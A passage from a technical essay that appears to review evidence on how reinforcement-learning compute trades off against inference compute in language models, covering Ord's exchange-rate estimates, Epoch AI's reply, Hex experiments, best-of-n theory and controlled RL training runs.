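The two models may also differ in other ways. Epoch AI considers it very possible that o3 started from GPT-4.1, a newer base model than GPT-4o, which o1 probably started from. A better base would let o3 reach a given score with less inference compute even with the same RL. Earlier in October 2025, Ord had warned in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that comparing released models counts such improvements as gains from RL. The 3x is therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of the extra RL compute alone.

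Ord also found that o3 needs about 3x as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This would fit r = 0.5 if GPT-5 had 10x as much RL compute as o3. But Ord inferred the 10x from the expected pattern, without a separate figure for it, so the comparison can't serve as evidence for the rate. If GPT-5 had 3x as much RL compute, the same gap would give r = 1, and if it had 100x as much, r would be 0.24.

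Ord argues that other companies' RL probably doesn't scale much better than OpenAI's, because their models perform about as well. But similar performance is weak evidence of similar slopes, since companies can reach the same score with different amounts of RL compute.

Programming contests give a different result. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper that reprints the two o1 graphs, describes o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra RL on coding. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. A hand-designed procedure tested and grouped the programs, then chose 50 to submit, and o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems with about 1,000 candidates for each whole problem and a much simpler way of choosing 50. o3 scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of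 about 360. o1-ioi passed that threshold only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem.

o3 thus did better with a tenth as many attempts or fewer. If it had about 10x more RL than o1, r would be above 1 when we count inference in attempts. This isn't a clean measurement, because o3's attempts may have been longer and its training data were fresher. o3 also did some of the checking inside each attempt, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of a faster one. Still, the result agrees with the figures for voting: extra RL seems to replace repeated attempts much more easily than it replaces longer reasoning.

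### Claude Sonnet before and after reasoning training

Ord compared two Anthropic models, one from before RL on reasoning and one from after it, to see how much of the gain remains when both write equally long answers. The earlier model was the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commonly called Sonnet 3.6. The later one, Sonnet 3.7, is probably the same model with RL on reasoning added. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had collected scores and token counts for both.

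Ord first drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different answer lengths. At Sonnet 3.6's answer length, the line's height above Sonnet 3.6's score is the gain from RL. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers, up to about 30x longer.

| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
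| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The slope of the same line converts the gain at equal length into an equivalent increase in inference. On the mock AIME, 45 points for 30x the tokens is about 30 points per tenfold increase, so a 4-point gain is equivalent to using about 1.4x the tokens. The figure is about 2x for MATH and at least 4x for GPQA Diamond, where the longer answers used more than 10x the tokens. For answers of the old length, the whole RL stage therefore helped no more than a modest increase in inference would have.

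These figures show how much of the benefit came with more compute per answer. They don't give a value of r, because Sonnet 3.6 presumably had little or no RL of this kind, and an increase from zero can't be expressed in orders of magnitude. Allowing longer answers raises the percentage from inference even if the training is the same.

Ho and Berg had found a more even split in the same data, with RL and longer thinking contributing about equally. They estimated how much additional pretraining would have produced each improvement. But they measured RL's contribution by running Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking switched off, and even then it wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6. Ord counts the benefit of those extra tokens as inference rather than RL. His method is better for estimating an exchange rate because that requires a comparison at equal inference compute.

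Neither method fully separates the effect of RL from that of the extra tokens. Sonnet 3.6 hadn't learned to make good use of answers 30x longer, so the 45 points on the mock AIME required both. Ord accepts this and describes RL as having "unlocked" the longer reasoning.

Sonnet 3.6 also may not be the right starting point. Anthropic described Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is consistent with that starting point but doesn't rule out other changes. If the base model also improved, RL contributed even less than the middle column of the table suggests, so this uncertainty doesn't weaken Ord's conclusion.

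### Does a GPT-sized jump need 1,000,000x more RL?

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100x more pretraining compute than the one before. Ord estimates that producing a similar improvement with RL would take about 1,000,000x more RL compute. The calculation has two steps:

1. 100x more training is worth about 1,000x more inference, which is three orders of magnitude.
2. Each order of magnitude of inference is worth two of RL, so three of inference are worth six of RL, or 1,000,000x.

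For the first step, Ord cites Jones's Hex experiment and a 2023 report from Epoch AI. But Jones found that 10x more training compute replaces about 15x of inference compute, so 100x more training replaces 15² = 225x, rather than Ord's 1,000x. Squaring 225 for the second step gives about 50,000x more RL, a twentieth of Ord's figure. Using the unrounded r of 0.55 instead of squaring reduces the 50,000x to about 19,000x. Keeping Ord's 1,000x but using r = 0.55 gives about 285,000x.

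Chaining the two rates also assumes that they apply to the same kind of system. Jones measured self-play training in a board game, while the second rate comes from language models taking a math exam. No one has measured both rates on a single language model and test, so an error in either carries through to the final answer.

In the *How well does RL scale* discussion, one commenter guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining (1,000x to 10,000x), instead of three times as many (1,000,000x). Ord agreed that growing answer lengths could explain part of the poor scaling, and in a later reply he used a figure of 100,000x.

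The practical conclusion depends on where in this range the answer lies. Ord notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs and appears to have spent about as much compute on RL as on pretraining. Scaling that up by 1,000,000x would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres of the original size. Even 50,000x would require 10 billion GPUs for the same length of time. A factor of 1,000 would require 200 million. That is still far out of reach as a single step, but much less absurd as a target for several years of better chips and longer training runs.

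### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI published a response to Ord. Epoch accepted that much of the gain from RL comes through longer outputs, and that extra inference often seems more efficient than extra RL for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer. But it thought the evidence for the 10,000x figure was weak, because Ord had read the slopes from a few points on graphs with no numbers on their compute axes.

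Ord's preprint includes a labelled version of the graphs, which resolves the objection about the axes, at least for relative amounts. The small number of data points is still a problem. Scaling trends are also often sensitive to details that only the company knows, which here include the length of o1's answers during training.

Epoch AI's more important objection is that RL methods have probably improved. It pointed to the scaling study by Khatri and colleagues, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In one comparison, the study's best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common method that scores each rollout against others for the same problem. If a new method doubled o1's RL slope to 33 points per order of magnitude and left the inference slope at 30, r would rise to 1.1. Going from 20% to 80% would then take about 66 times as much RL compute, rather than thousands of times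 as much.

But OpenAI's slope might not double. OpenAI hasn't said what RL method it used for o1, and that method may already have been better than GRPO. Khatri and colleagues also used much less compute than OpenAI, and a steeper curve can reach its ceiling sooner. Better training might also raise the inference slope, which would offset some of the increase in r.

Epoch AI also argued that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient at the time of o1 and o3, since RL was a small part of the total training cost. It expected that better and more varied training tasks had improved the slope since then. This is plausible, but the average slope over the whole o3 curve is about the same as in the first o1 graph, even though the last tenfold increase belongs to a newer model.

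In a footnote, Epoch AI gave a reason r might instead be lower. Ord's figures mostly cover longer reasoning and leave out other ways of using inference compute, such as generating several answers and picking the best. Combining these with longer reasoning could make inference more productive than Ord assumed.

### Curves from 2026

Meta and Microsoft AI both published training curves in 2026, but neither set gives a new value of r. Meta's April graphs for Muse Spark show accuracy rising log-linearly with the number of RL steps. Its inference graph varies the number of parallel agents and focuses on how long the user waits. The slopes can't be compared because the graphs have no common scale.

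Meta reports both pass@1 and pass@16 on its training problems throughout the RL run, which could in principle give an exchange rate. For example, if pass@16 was 60% at step 1,000 and pass@1 reached 60% at step 5,000, five times as many steps would have replaced 16 attempts. This rate would apply only to repeated attempts, and it would assume a perfect way to recognise the right answer among the 16. It would also overstate how well RL works on new problems, because the model had trained on the problems used to measure it.

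Microsoft AI's June curve for MAI-Thinking-1 shows a roughly log-linear climb on AIME 2025. During the climb, the company raised the maximum answer length from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in four doublings. At 30 points per order of magnitude, if answers grew by the full 16x, the extra length would add 36 points without any further RL. The actual effect was probably smaller, because the company set the early limits for a stage when the model rarely needed long answers.

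The training rewards changed as well. Microsoft AI subtracted a penalty equal to 0.25 × (share of rollouts that solved the problem) × (answer length / maximum length). For a problem that 80% of rollouts solved, a 4,000-token answer lost 0.1 of reward under the 8,000-token limit but only 0.0125 under the 64,000-token limit. At 128,000 tokens, the company dropped the penalty. As training continued, the model could therefore write longer answers and lost less reward for doing so. Longer answers also make each step use more compute, so a line that is straight when plotted against steps wouldn't be straight when plotted against compute. And since the company sometimes switched to a newer base model during training, the curve includes some gains from pretraining.

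AIME is no longer much use for extending these curves. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 exam, which leaves almost no room to measure the effect of another 10x of either kind of compute. A new estimate would need a harder test and probably much longer answers.

The inference slope may be lower for very long answers. In a 2026 forum comment, Ord noted that published curves stop well short of the million tokens that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can hold in context. Past that limit, a model has to replace its earlier reasoning with a summary, and Ord guesses that each additional token would then raise scores slightly less. If the inference slope fell from 30 points to 25 and the RL slope stayed at 16.5, r would rise from 0.55 to 0.66.

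## Theories of why training and inference substitute for each other

Jones expected search during play to take much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. In Hex, a player with a rating of −750 might use 10^15 FLOP of training and 10^8 FLOP of search per move, a ratio of ten million to one. Jones's explanation is that search deals with only one position, while training has to cover them all. A 9×9 board allows far more than ten million positions, so what the player learns from one position must also apply to others, or the ratio would be much larger.

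The need to cover all positions in training explains why a FLOP of search improves performance so much more than a FLOP of training, but it doesn't explain the exchange exponent, r. If this need multiplies the training compute required by a fixed factor, every equal-performance curve moves along the training axis and keeps its slope, so ten times more training would still replace the same multiple of search. To explain r, a theory has to show how quickly the returns to each kind of compute diminish.

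### A contest of random numbers

Jones also describes a toy model, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. Suppose A draws 20 numbers and B draws 10. The highest of the 30 is equally likely to be any of them, and 20 of them belong to A, so A wins two thirds of the time. In general, A's chance of winning is

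C_A / (C_A + C_B)

where C_A and C_B are the two players' compute. Hex players with twice as much training compute as their opponents also won roughly two thirds of their games. Jones suggests that each Hex player might have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, with the game going to whoever picks the better one.

In Elo terms, the model predicts a gap of 400·log10(C_A/C_B), which is 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute, or 120 points per doubling. Brown's rule of thumb for Go is also 120 points per doubling. Jones measured about 500 points per tenfold increase in Hex. He said the resemblance might be "serendipity" and wanted to see whether it held in other games. Neumann and Gros later found only about 220 points per tenfold increase in Connect Four and Pentago, so a player with twice the compute would win 59% of games instead of the predicted 67%.

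The toy model has only one kind of compute, so it can't give an exchange rate between training and search without a further assumption about how they combine. They have to multiply, because if they added, 10^8 FLOP of search would make no difference next to 10^15 FLOP of training. If the number of draws is T^0.75 × S^0.625, where T is training compute and S is search compute, the model reproduces the Hex trade-off formula's 300 Elo per tenfold increase in training and 250 per tenfold increase in search. The exponents, and therefore their ratio of 1.2, come from the Hex data and are not predicted by the model.

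### Training as stored search

The gains from training and search should multiply because each makes the other more effective. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) describes a cycle in which search finds good answers and learning "internalizes these discoveries", which improves the next search. AlphaZero was trained this way.

Suppose training taught a network to match its own 64-node search perfectly. The new network could then play as well with one node as the old one did with 64. If a 64-node search helped the new network as much as it had helped the old one, the new network with 64 nodes would play as well as the old one with 64 × 64 = 4,096.

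Real networks learn only part of what a search finds, and each round takes more training than the one before. At the Hex rate of r = 1.2, replacing 64x of search takes 64^(1/1.2), or about 32x, more training compute. At r = 0.5, it takes 64², or about 4,100x. AlphaZero's success is strong evidence that training can store the results of search, but the idea doesn't specify how much compute this takes.

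Language models can search by making repeated attempts at a problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and a perfect checker picks out any right answer, N attempts succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

To have an even chance of solving a problem, a model needs 69 attempts if p is 1%, 34 if p is 2%, and about 7 if p is 10%. So for hard problems, multiplying p by some factor divides the number of attempts needed by nearly the same factor. If 10x more RL raises p from 1% to 10%, r is about 1. If it raises p only to 3%, the model needs 23 attempts instead of 69, and r is about 0.5. More RL can't reduce the number of attempts below one, just as it can't reduce search in Hex below one node.

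The formula also shows that training and search can be redundant when applied to the same problems. Ousherovitch and Tewari point out that raising p from 50% to 90% hardly matters to a user who makes 100 attempts, because at least one would almost certainly succeed anyway. They propose weighting each problem in RL by N(1 − p)^(N−1), the rate at which the chance of success in N attempts rises with p. With 16 attempts, this gives a problem with p = 1% about 64 times the weight of one with p = 25%. This training makes repeated attempts more valuable instead of replacing them, so r depends partly on what developers train for.

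### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a model draws n answers, a scoring function ranks them, and the user sees only the best. This makes good answers more likely without changing the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far the procedure moves the distribution of answers. It is the average, over the answers the procedure produces, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one.

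There is a standard formula for best-of-n, and we can derive it by ranking all possible answers from worst to best. Let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. All n draws land below u with probability u^n, so the best of them has a probability density of n·u^(n−1), compared with 1 for a single draw. The average logarithm of that ratio is

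log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

because log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. These are natural logarithms. For n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84. This corresponds to a typical ratio of e^1.84, so the chosen answers are about six times as likely under best-of-16 as in a single draw.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. The bound is close to the true value when the model rarely gives the same answer twice, but it can be far too high when there are only a few possible answers. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, one right and one wrong, the divergence cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

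Beirami and colleagues also showed that the best of n answers beats a single answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is two thirds for n = 2 and 94% for n = 16. The random-number model gives the same limit when the highest of n draws is compared with one other draw.

A developer can have a model make 16 attempts at each question during training, keep the best, and train the model to produce answers like it, rather than have it make 16 attempts at every question a user asks. If the trained model matched the distribution of these best-of-16 answers exactly, it would do as well in one attempt as the old model did in 16, using a sixteenth of the inference compute. Meta trained its language model Llama 2 partly on best-of-n answers, where n is the number of attempts. BoNBoN, a method that Ousherovitch and Tewari discuss, trains a model to approximate the best-of-n distribution with a single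 sample.

RL can move a model in much the same direction. Developers often add a penalty for straying from the original model. The ideal model then gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Beirami and colleagues, later work showed that for large n, best-of-n gets close to the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect RL and repeated attempts to substitute for each other. But KL divergence measures the change in probabilities, not the FLOP of training needed to make that change, so the theory doesn't determine r.

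Training also has an advantage in choosing the best answer. According to *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, best-of-n depends critically on the quality of the scoring function. RL on mathematics can score answers against a key, but a user with a new problem has no key and may have to rely on a majority vote. This could explain why, in OpenAI's results, RL seemed to replace votes at a much better rate (r of about 2.5) than it replaced longer reasoning, though those results don't test the explanation.

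### How little information RL provides

None of this explains why r would be only about 0.5 for longer reasoning in language models when it is 1.2 in Hex. Ord's preprint notes that poor returns to RL are consistent with how little information RL gives a model to learn from, which Ord had quantified earlier in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

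In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but a trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that each new token provides about 3 bits. In RL with checked answers, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns anything. DeepSeek's models, for example, received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which provides at most one bit (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Science News). For tasks that take a million tokens, RL would provide less than one bit per million tokens.

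The less predictable a reward is, the more a model can learn from it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) puts the useful information from k attempts at k·H bits, where H is the entropy of the reward. If a model succeeds 25% of the time, H is 0.81 bits, so 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens each provide 13 bits. By Ord's estimate, the same 160,000 tokens of pretraining would provide 480,000 bits, about 37,000 times as much.

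Some bits are more useful than others, though. Much of the information in a web page is irrelevant to solving mathematics problems, while the reward always measures success at the task. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* argues that RL provides a sparser but cleaner signal, which a model can learn from by changing very little. Ord also notes that these figures are only upper limits on learning, and that partial credit could raise the limit for RL. His best guess is that the shortage of information makes RL's benefits narrower, but not shallower in the areas it trains. If so, the shortage wouldn't explain a shallow slope on AIME, since competition mathematics is one of the main areas reasoning models train on.

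A reply to Ord's essay raised a more basic objection. Suppose RL needs 10,000 times as much compute as it would with a richer signal. The score then becomes

P = a·log10(R/10,000) = a·log10(R) − 4a

with inference held fixed and the constant left out. The whole curve moves four orders of magnitude to the right, but 10x more compute still adds a points. Since r is a/b, it doesn't change either. A shortage of information can lower r only if it gets worse as training continues. Ord agreed that the argument had the wrong shape to explain the shallow slope, although he thought it might still explain part of it.

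The shortage could get worse in several ways. Rewards become more predictable as a model improves, and at a 99% success rate each one carries only 0.08 bits. But developers can replace easy problems with harder ones. Microsoft AI trains only on problems with success rates between 10% and 80%, which keeps each reward above 0.46 bits, so predictability can't reduce the information per reward by much more than half of the maximum. A model can also learn quirks of its training problems that don't help on the test, though more varied problems would reduce this. Finally, attempts could get longer.

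### When rollouts grow during training

Suppose the length of each rollout grows in proportion to the number of training steps so far, and each step uses the same number of rollouts. Step 1,000 then takes ten times as much compute as step 100. Adding up all the steps gives a total proportional to the square of their number:

R ∝ s², so s ∝ R^(1/2)

where s is the number of steps. A developer who spends 100x more compute gets only 10x more steps. If the score rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in steps, it rises by half that amount for each tenfold increase in compute, so the RL slope halves and r halves with it. More generally, if length grows as s^k, the slope falls by a factor of k + 1.

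Ord worked through this argument in the same discussion, using the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero as his example. As Ord reads a chart in DeepSeek's paper, answers grew linearly from 500 to 9,000 tokens over 8,000 training steps, though no one was trying to make them longer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how the DeepSeek models reason, also says the paper reported that answers lengthened as training progressed.

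Because answers started at 500 tokens instead of zero, the slope doesn't halve straight away. The table below applies Ord's figures, using tokens as a rough measure of compute.

| Training steps | Answer length (tokens) | Total tokens per rollout slot | Increase in total from 10x more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 585 | 43,000 | – |
| 800 | 1,350 | 740,000 | 17x |
| 8,000 | 9,000 | 38 million | 51x |

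A rollout slot is one of the attempts that the model makes at each step. Over the last tenfold increase in steps, compute rises by 1.71 orders of magnitude, so the slope is 1/1.71, or 58%, of what it would be if answers stayed the same length. An r of 1.2 would fall to 0.7. If the slope fully halved, r would fall to 0.6, close to the estimates from OpenAI's curves.

The argument also suggests why Hex would be different. A game on a 9×9 board lasts at most 81 moves, and Jones kept the search at 64 nodes per move throughout training. A larger network could therefore increase the compute per game, but games couldn't keep getting longer.

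But rollouts don't always grow in language models either. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), one model's answers did grow, from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 iterations. However, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, describes two runs in which length levelled off at about 9,000 and 5,000 tokens, well below their limits of 24,000 and 16,000. *Rank-R1* (2025) found no noticeable growth in models trained to rank documents by relevance, perhaps because the task needs less reasoning and the models had already learned to follow instructions. In *Beyond Markovian* (2025), three models that already tended to check and revise their work dropped redundant text, which shortened their answers on most mathematics tests.

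When rollouts do get longer, some of the added length is wasted. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied RL to a trillion-parameter model, found that answers kept getting longer even on simple questions that the model got right on its first attempt. The paper attributes this to a training formula that implicitly gave more credit to longer answers. Raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length but brought little extra reward. If wasted tokens are the reason for a shallow RL slope, developers could make the slope steeper by controlling answer length, and r would rise.

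These experiments show that rollout length can grow quickly, but they don't test whether the growth lowers r. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without a limit on rollout length, then compare the two RL slopes using answers of equal length.

OpenAI's o1 curve also poses a problem for the episode-length argument, which can explain an r of 0.5 only if OpenAI held answer length roughly constant on the test while rollouts grew in training. If o1's test answers had instead grown in proportion to training steps, 100x more RL compute would have made them 10x longer. The extra length alone would then account for about 30 of the 33 points gained on the RL graph, and r would be about 0.05.

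## Controlled training runs with language models

Much of the uncertainty about o1's exchange rate comes from details that OpenAI left out, especially how long the model's answers were at each stage of training. Open experiments can report such details, but most vary only one kind of compute, so they measure parts of r rather than r itself.

### How quickly RL gains level off

Khatri and colleagues varied only RL training. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 other problems from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. Their S-shaped law separates the ceiling from efficiency, which depends on the halfway point (Rmid) and the steepness (B). A score moves from 10% to 90% of its total gain when compute rises by a factor of 81^(1/B), shown in the last column of this table.

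| Run | Rmid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling | Compute increase from 10% to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 10x |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 10x |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 13x |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 14x |
| Maths and code together, maths score | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 | 9x |
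| Maths and code together, code score | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 | 56x |

In most of these runs, nearly all of the improvement happens within about a tenfold increase in compute. The exchange exponent would therefore fall from its highest value to almost zero within a single run. The longest run, which used the larger batches, lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours, excluding the first 1,500, when scores rise quickly, and it closely predicted the rest. According to that curve, the final doubling of compute brought only about 5% of the total gain, or at most 3 points. A power law fitted to the same data would have predicted a ceiling of 100%.

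OpenAI's RL curves, by contrast, stay roughly straight over a 100x range of RL compute for o1 alone and 10,000x for o1 and o3 together, possibly because Khatri and colleagues trained the same base model on the same problems many times. A company that keeps adding new problems, or moves to a better base model, can start a new S-curve before the last one flattens. The long-run slope then depends on the supply of new tasks and models as well as on compute.

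The choice of algorithm changes both the slope and the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues replaced one component of their best recipe at a time and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. When they switched the loss function (the formula that turns rewards into updates) from CISPO to DAPO, B fell from 2.01 to 1.77 and the ceiling stayed about the same. If r were 0.5 with CISPO, it would be about 0.44 with DAPO, so 10x more RL compute would replace 2.8x of inference compute instead of 3.2x. But in an earlier, weaker recipe, DAPO also had a much lower ceiling. The effect of one component therefore depends on the others, and whole recipes can differ by far more than the 14% gap in B between these two losses.

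A recipe that performs worse at first can also perform better later. With the longer answer limit, the model needed more than four times as much compute to reach half its gain, but its ceiling was 3.5 points higher. The standard error margin on these ceilings is about 2 points, so this difference is probably real, but the difference between the standard run and the mixed run's maths score may not be.

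Even a single run can have different slopes on different subjects. In the mixed run, B was almost twice as high for maths as for code. Cheng and colleagues also found that their fitted curves predicted later scores well on maths tests but less reliably on coding and planning. An r measured on AIME could therefore be quite wrong for programming, even for the same model.

### What counts as RL compute

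Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, which give generation a larger share of RL compute than FLOP do. They used 64 of their 80 GPUs to generate rollouts and 16 to update the model. By the usual estimate, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP. Generation uses more GPU time per FLOP because a model writes one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. One of their improvements, running generation and updates side by side, raised B by reducing idle time. This saves developers GPU time, but a FLOP count would miss at least part of the saving.

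The split of RL compute between generating answers, updating the model and grading also matters. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) varied this split while holding total RL compute roughly fixed, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When simple rules graded the 3-billion-parameter model's answers, training reward was highest with about 72% of compute going to updates. When a second model graded each step of the reasoning, the best share was about 44%, partly because the grading used so much compute.

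On separate maths tests, the best result for each type of reward usually came from the runs with more updates. These results ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 problems, where the sampling error is about 2 points, so they are too close to tell which type of reward is better. They show why "10x more RL compute" is an incomplete description. It could mean ten times as many rollouts, ten times as many updates or a grader that uses more compute, and each might give a different r.

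Some improvements save compute without changing r. *sGPO* (2026) used a one-time profiling pass before training and matched DAPO's accuracy on maths with 2.5 to 3.1 times less total compute. The profiling pass uses inference before training, so it doesn't trade training compute against the compute spent when the model is used. If the saving is the same factor at every scale, r stays the same. At r = 0.5, a developer who kept the old RL budget could reach the same score with 1.6 to 1.8 times less inference.

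### How the base model changes the slope

In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the larger Scout model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score using a sixth of its RL compute. Scout differs from the smaller model in several ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the question more systematically in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by training small language models on chess. They varied pretraining and RL compute, both measured in FLOP, but not inference compute.

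Their models read and write chess moves as text, with a vocabulary of just 81 tokens. Training has three stages:

1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict moves in games between human players.
2. It then learns from examples to write out several possible continuations of a game before choosing one. This is its chain of thought, made up entirely of chess moves.
3. In RL, it attempts puzzles that have a single correct solution. It receives a reward of 1 if every move is right and 0 otherwise.

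Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They then ran RL on four of the sizes, from 20 million to 680 million, starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. This gave 36 combinations. Within the range they tested, puzzle scores rose log-linearly with RL compute, and they summarised the results as

P = f(L) + g(N, T) × log10(R/R_ref)

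where L is the model's error at predicting human moves, N its number of parameters, T its number of pretraining tokens, R its RL compute, and R_ref a fixed reference amount. Pretraining enters the formula twice. It raises the score that a model reaches with a given amount of RL, through f, and it raises the RL slope, g. The correlation between the slope and the logarithm of T was 0.84. Model size had a weaker effect.

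A rate measured on one base model may therefore not hold for another. Suppose that 10x more RL adds 10 points to a model with little pretraining and 15 points to the same model after more pretraining. If 10x more inference adds 30 points to both, r rises from 0.33 to 0.5. But pretraining may also make a model better at using extra inference. If 10x more inference instead added 45 points to the model with more pretraining, r would stay at 0.33. The chess experiment can't distinguish these cases because it didn't measure the inference slope.

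The same runs show how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. At small budgets, nearly all the compute should go to pretraining, because starting RL earlier doesn't make up for a weaker base model. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The fitted formula gave RL shares of about 20% for 50 million parameters and 28% for 680 million, each at the budget where that size first became the best choice.

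These shares imply an exchange rate between pretraining and RL. At the best split, one more FLOP must add the same amount to the score in either stage. If 10x more pretraining adds p points and 10x more RL adds a, one more FLOP adds an amount proportional to p divided by the pretraining compute, or a divided by the RL compute. Setting the two equal gives

RL compute / pretraining compute = a/p

An RL share of 28% means p is 2.6 times a, and a share of 20% means it is 4 times a. One order of magnitude of pretraining was thus worth about 2.6 to 4 orders of magnitude of RL. Ord estimated that a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000,000x more RL instead of 100x more pretraining. This assumes a ratio of three, which is within this range.

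The agreement lends some support to Ord's estimate, but it may be a coincidence. The chess ratios apply to small changes around the best split, whereas Ord's calculation covers six orders of magnitude. The extra pretraining in chess only added tokens for a model of fixed size, while each new GPT was also larger. At an RL share of 5%, the ratio would be 19, so it varies with the budget.

Shen and colleagues warn against using their chess figures to predict how ordinary language models will behave, but they found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematical text. When they ran RL on checkpoints with 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining, those with more pretraining improved faster. On easy chess puzzles, the best models' slopes looked shallow because their scores were already close to the maximum, so a test that is too easy can hide the benefit of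 a better base model.

### Longer reasoning after more RL

Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *T1*, varied both RL training and inference. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and first trained it on examples of reasoning that included mistakes and corrections. During RL, the model made 64 attempts at each problem. They then tested checkpoints from several stages of RL with different limits on chain-of-thought length. When the reasoning reached the limit, they cut it off and had the original Qwen model write an answer from the partial reasoning.

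Before RL, raising the limit hardly improved the scores. The same was true after 30% of the RL steps. By 60%, longer reasoning helped considerably, and at the end of training the scores rose as follows between the shortest and longest limits:

| Test | Before RL, normal length | After RL, shortest limit | After RL, longest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 24.9% | 30% | 50% |
| Omni-MATH-500 | 34.6% | 38% | 49% |
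| MATH500 | 83.4% | 86% | 92% |

On all three tests, the fully trained model did better at its shortest limit than the earlier model did at its normal length. The two checkpoints have no score in common, so comparing them doesn't give an exchange rate between RL compute and inference compute. Inference could not replace all of the RL, at least within the lengths that Hou and colleagues tested.

The results also conflict with the simple model's assumption that RL and inference act independently. We can represent the interaction with one more term:

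P = a·x + b·y + d·x·y + c

where x and y are the orders of magnitude of RL and inference compute added since some starting point. The RL slope is now a + d·y and the inference slope is b + d·x, so

r = (a + d·y) / (b + d·x)

Suppose a model starts at 25%, with a = 5, b = 5 and d = 15. Ten times as much RL alone raises its score to 30%, and so does ten times as much inference alone. Both together raise it to 50%, compared with 35% if the effects were independent. Initially r is 1, but it falls to 5/20 = 0.25 after the tenfold increase in RL, because extra inference has become more useful. If inference then also increases tenfold, r returns to 20/20 = 1.

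With an interaction like this, r depends on where both slopes were measured. OpenAI's inference graph presumably shows a finished model, which benefits especially from longer reasoning. An r calculated from that slope may be too low for a model with less RL, and too high for a model with much more RL unless that model also reasons for longer.

However, the size of the interaction in T1 is uncertain. The horizontal axis shows the maximum length allowed rather than the number of tokens used. Models at earlier stages of RL wrote shorter answers, and an answer that ends before the limit can't benefit from a higher one, so some of the lines may be flat because the models didn't use the extra tokens. Short limits may also understate what the fully trained model can do, since they cut off its reasoning and it hadn't learned to finish early. Both problems would exaggerate the interaction. Hou and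 colleagues also report RL steps rather than FLOP.

### Pretraining against repeated attempts

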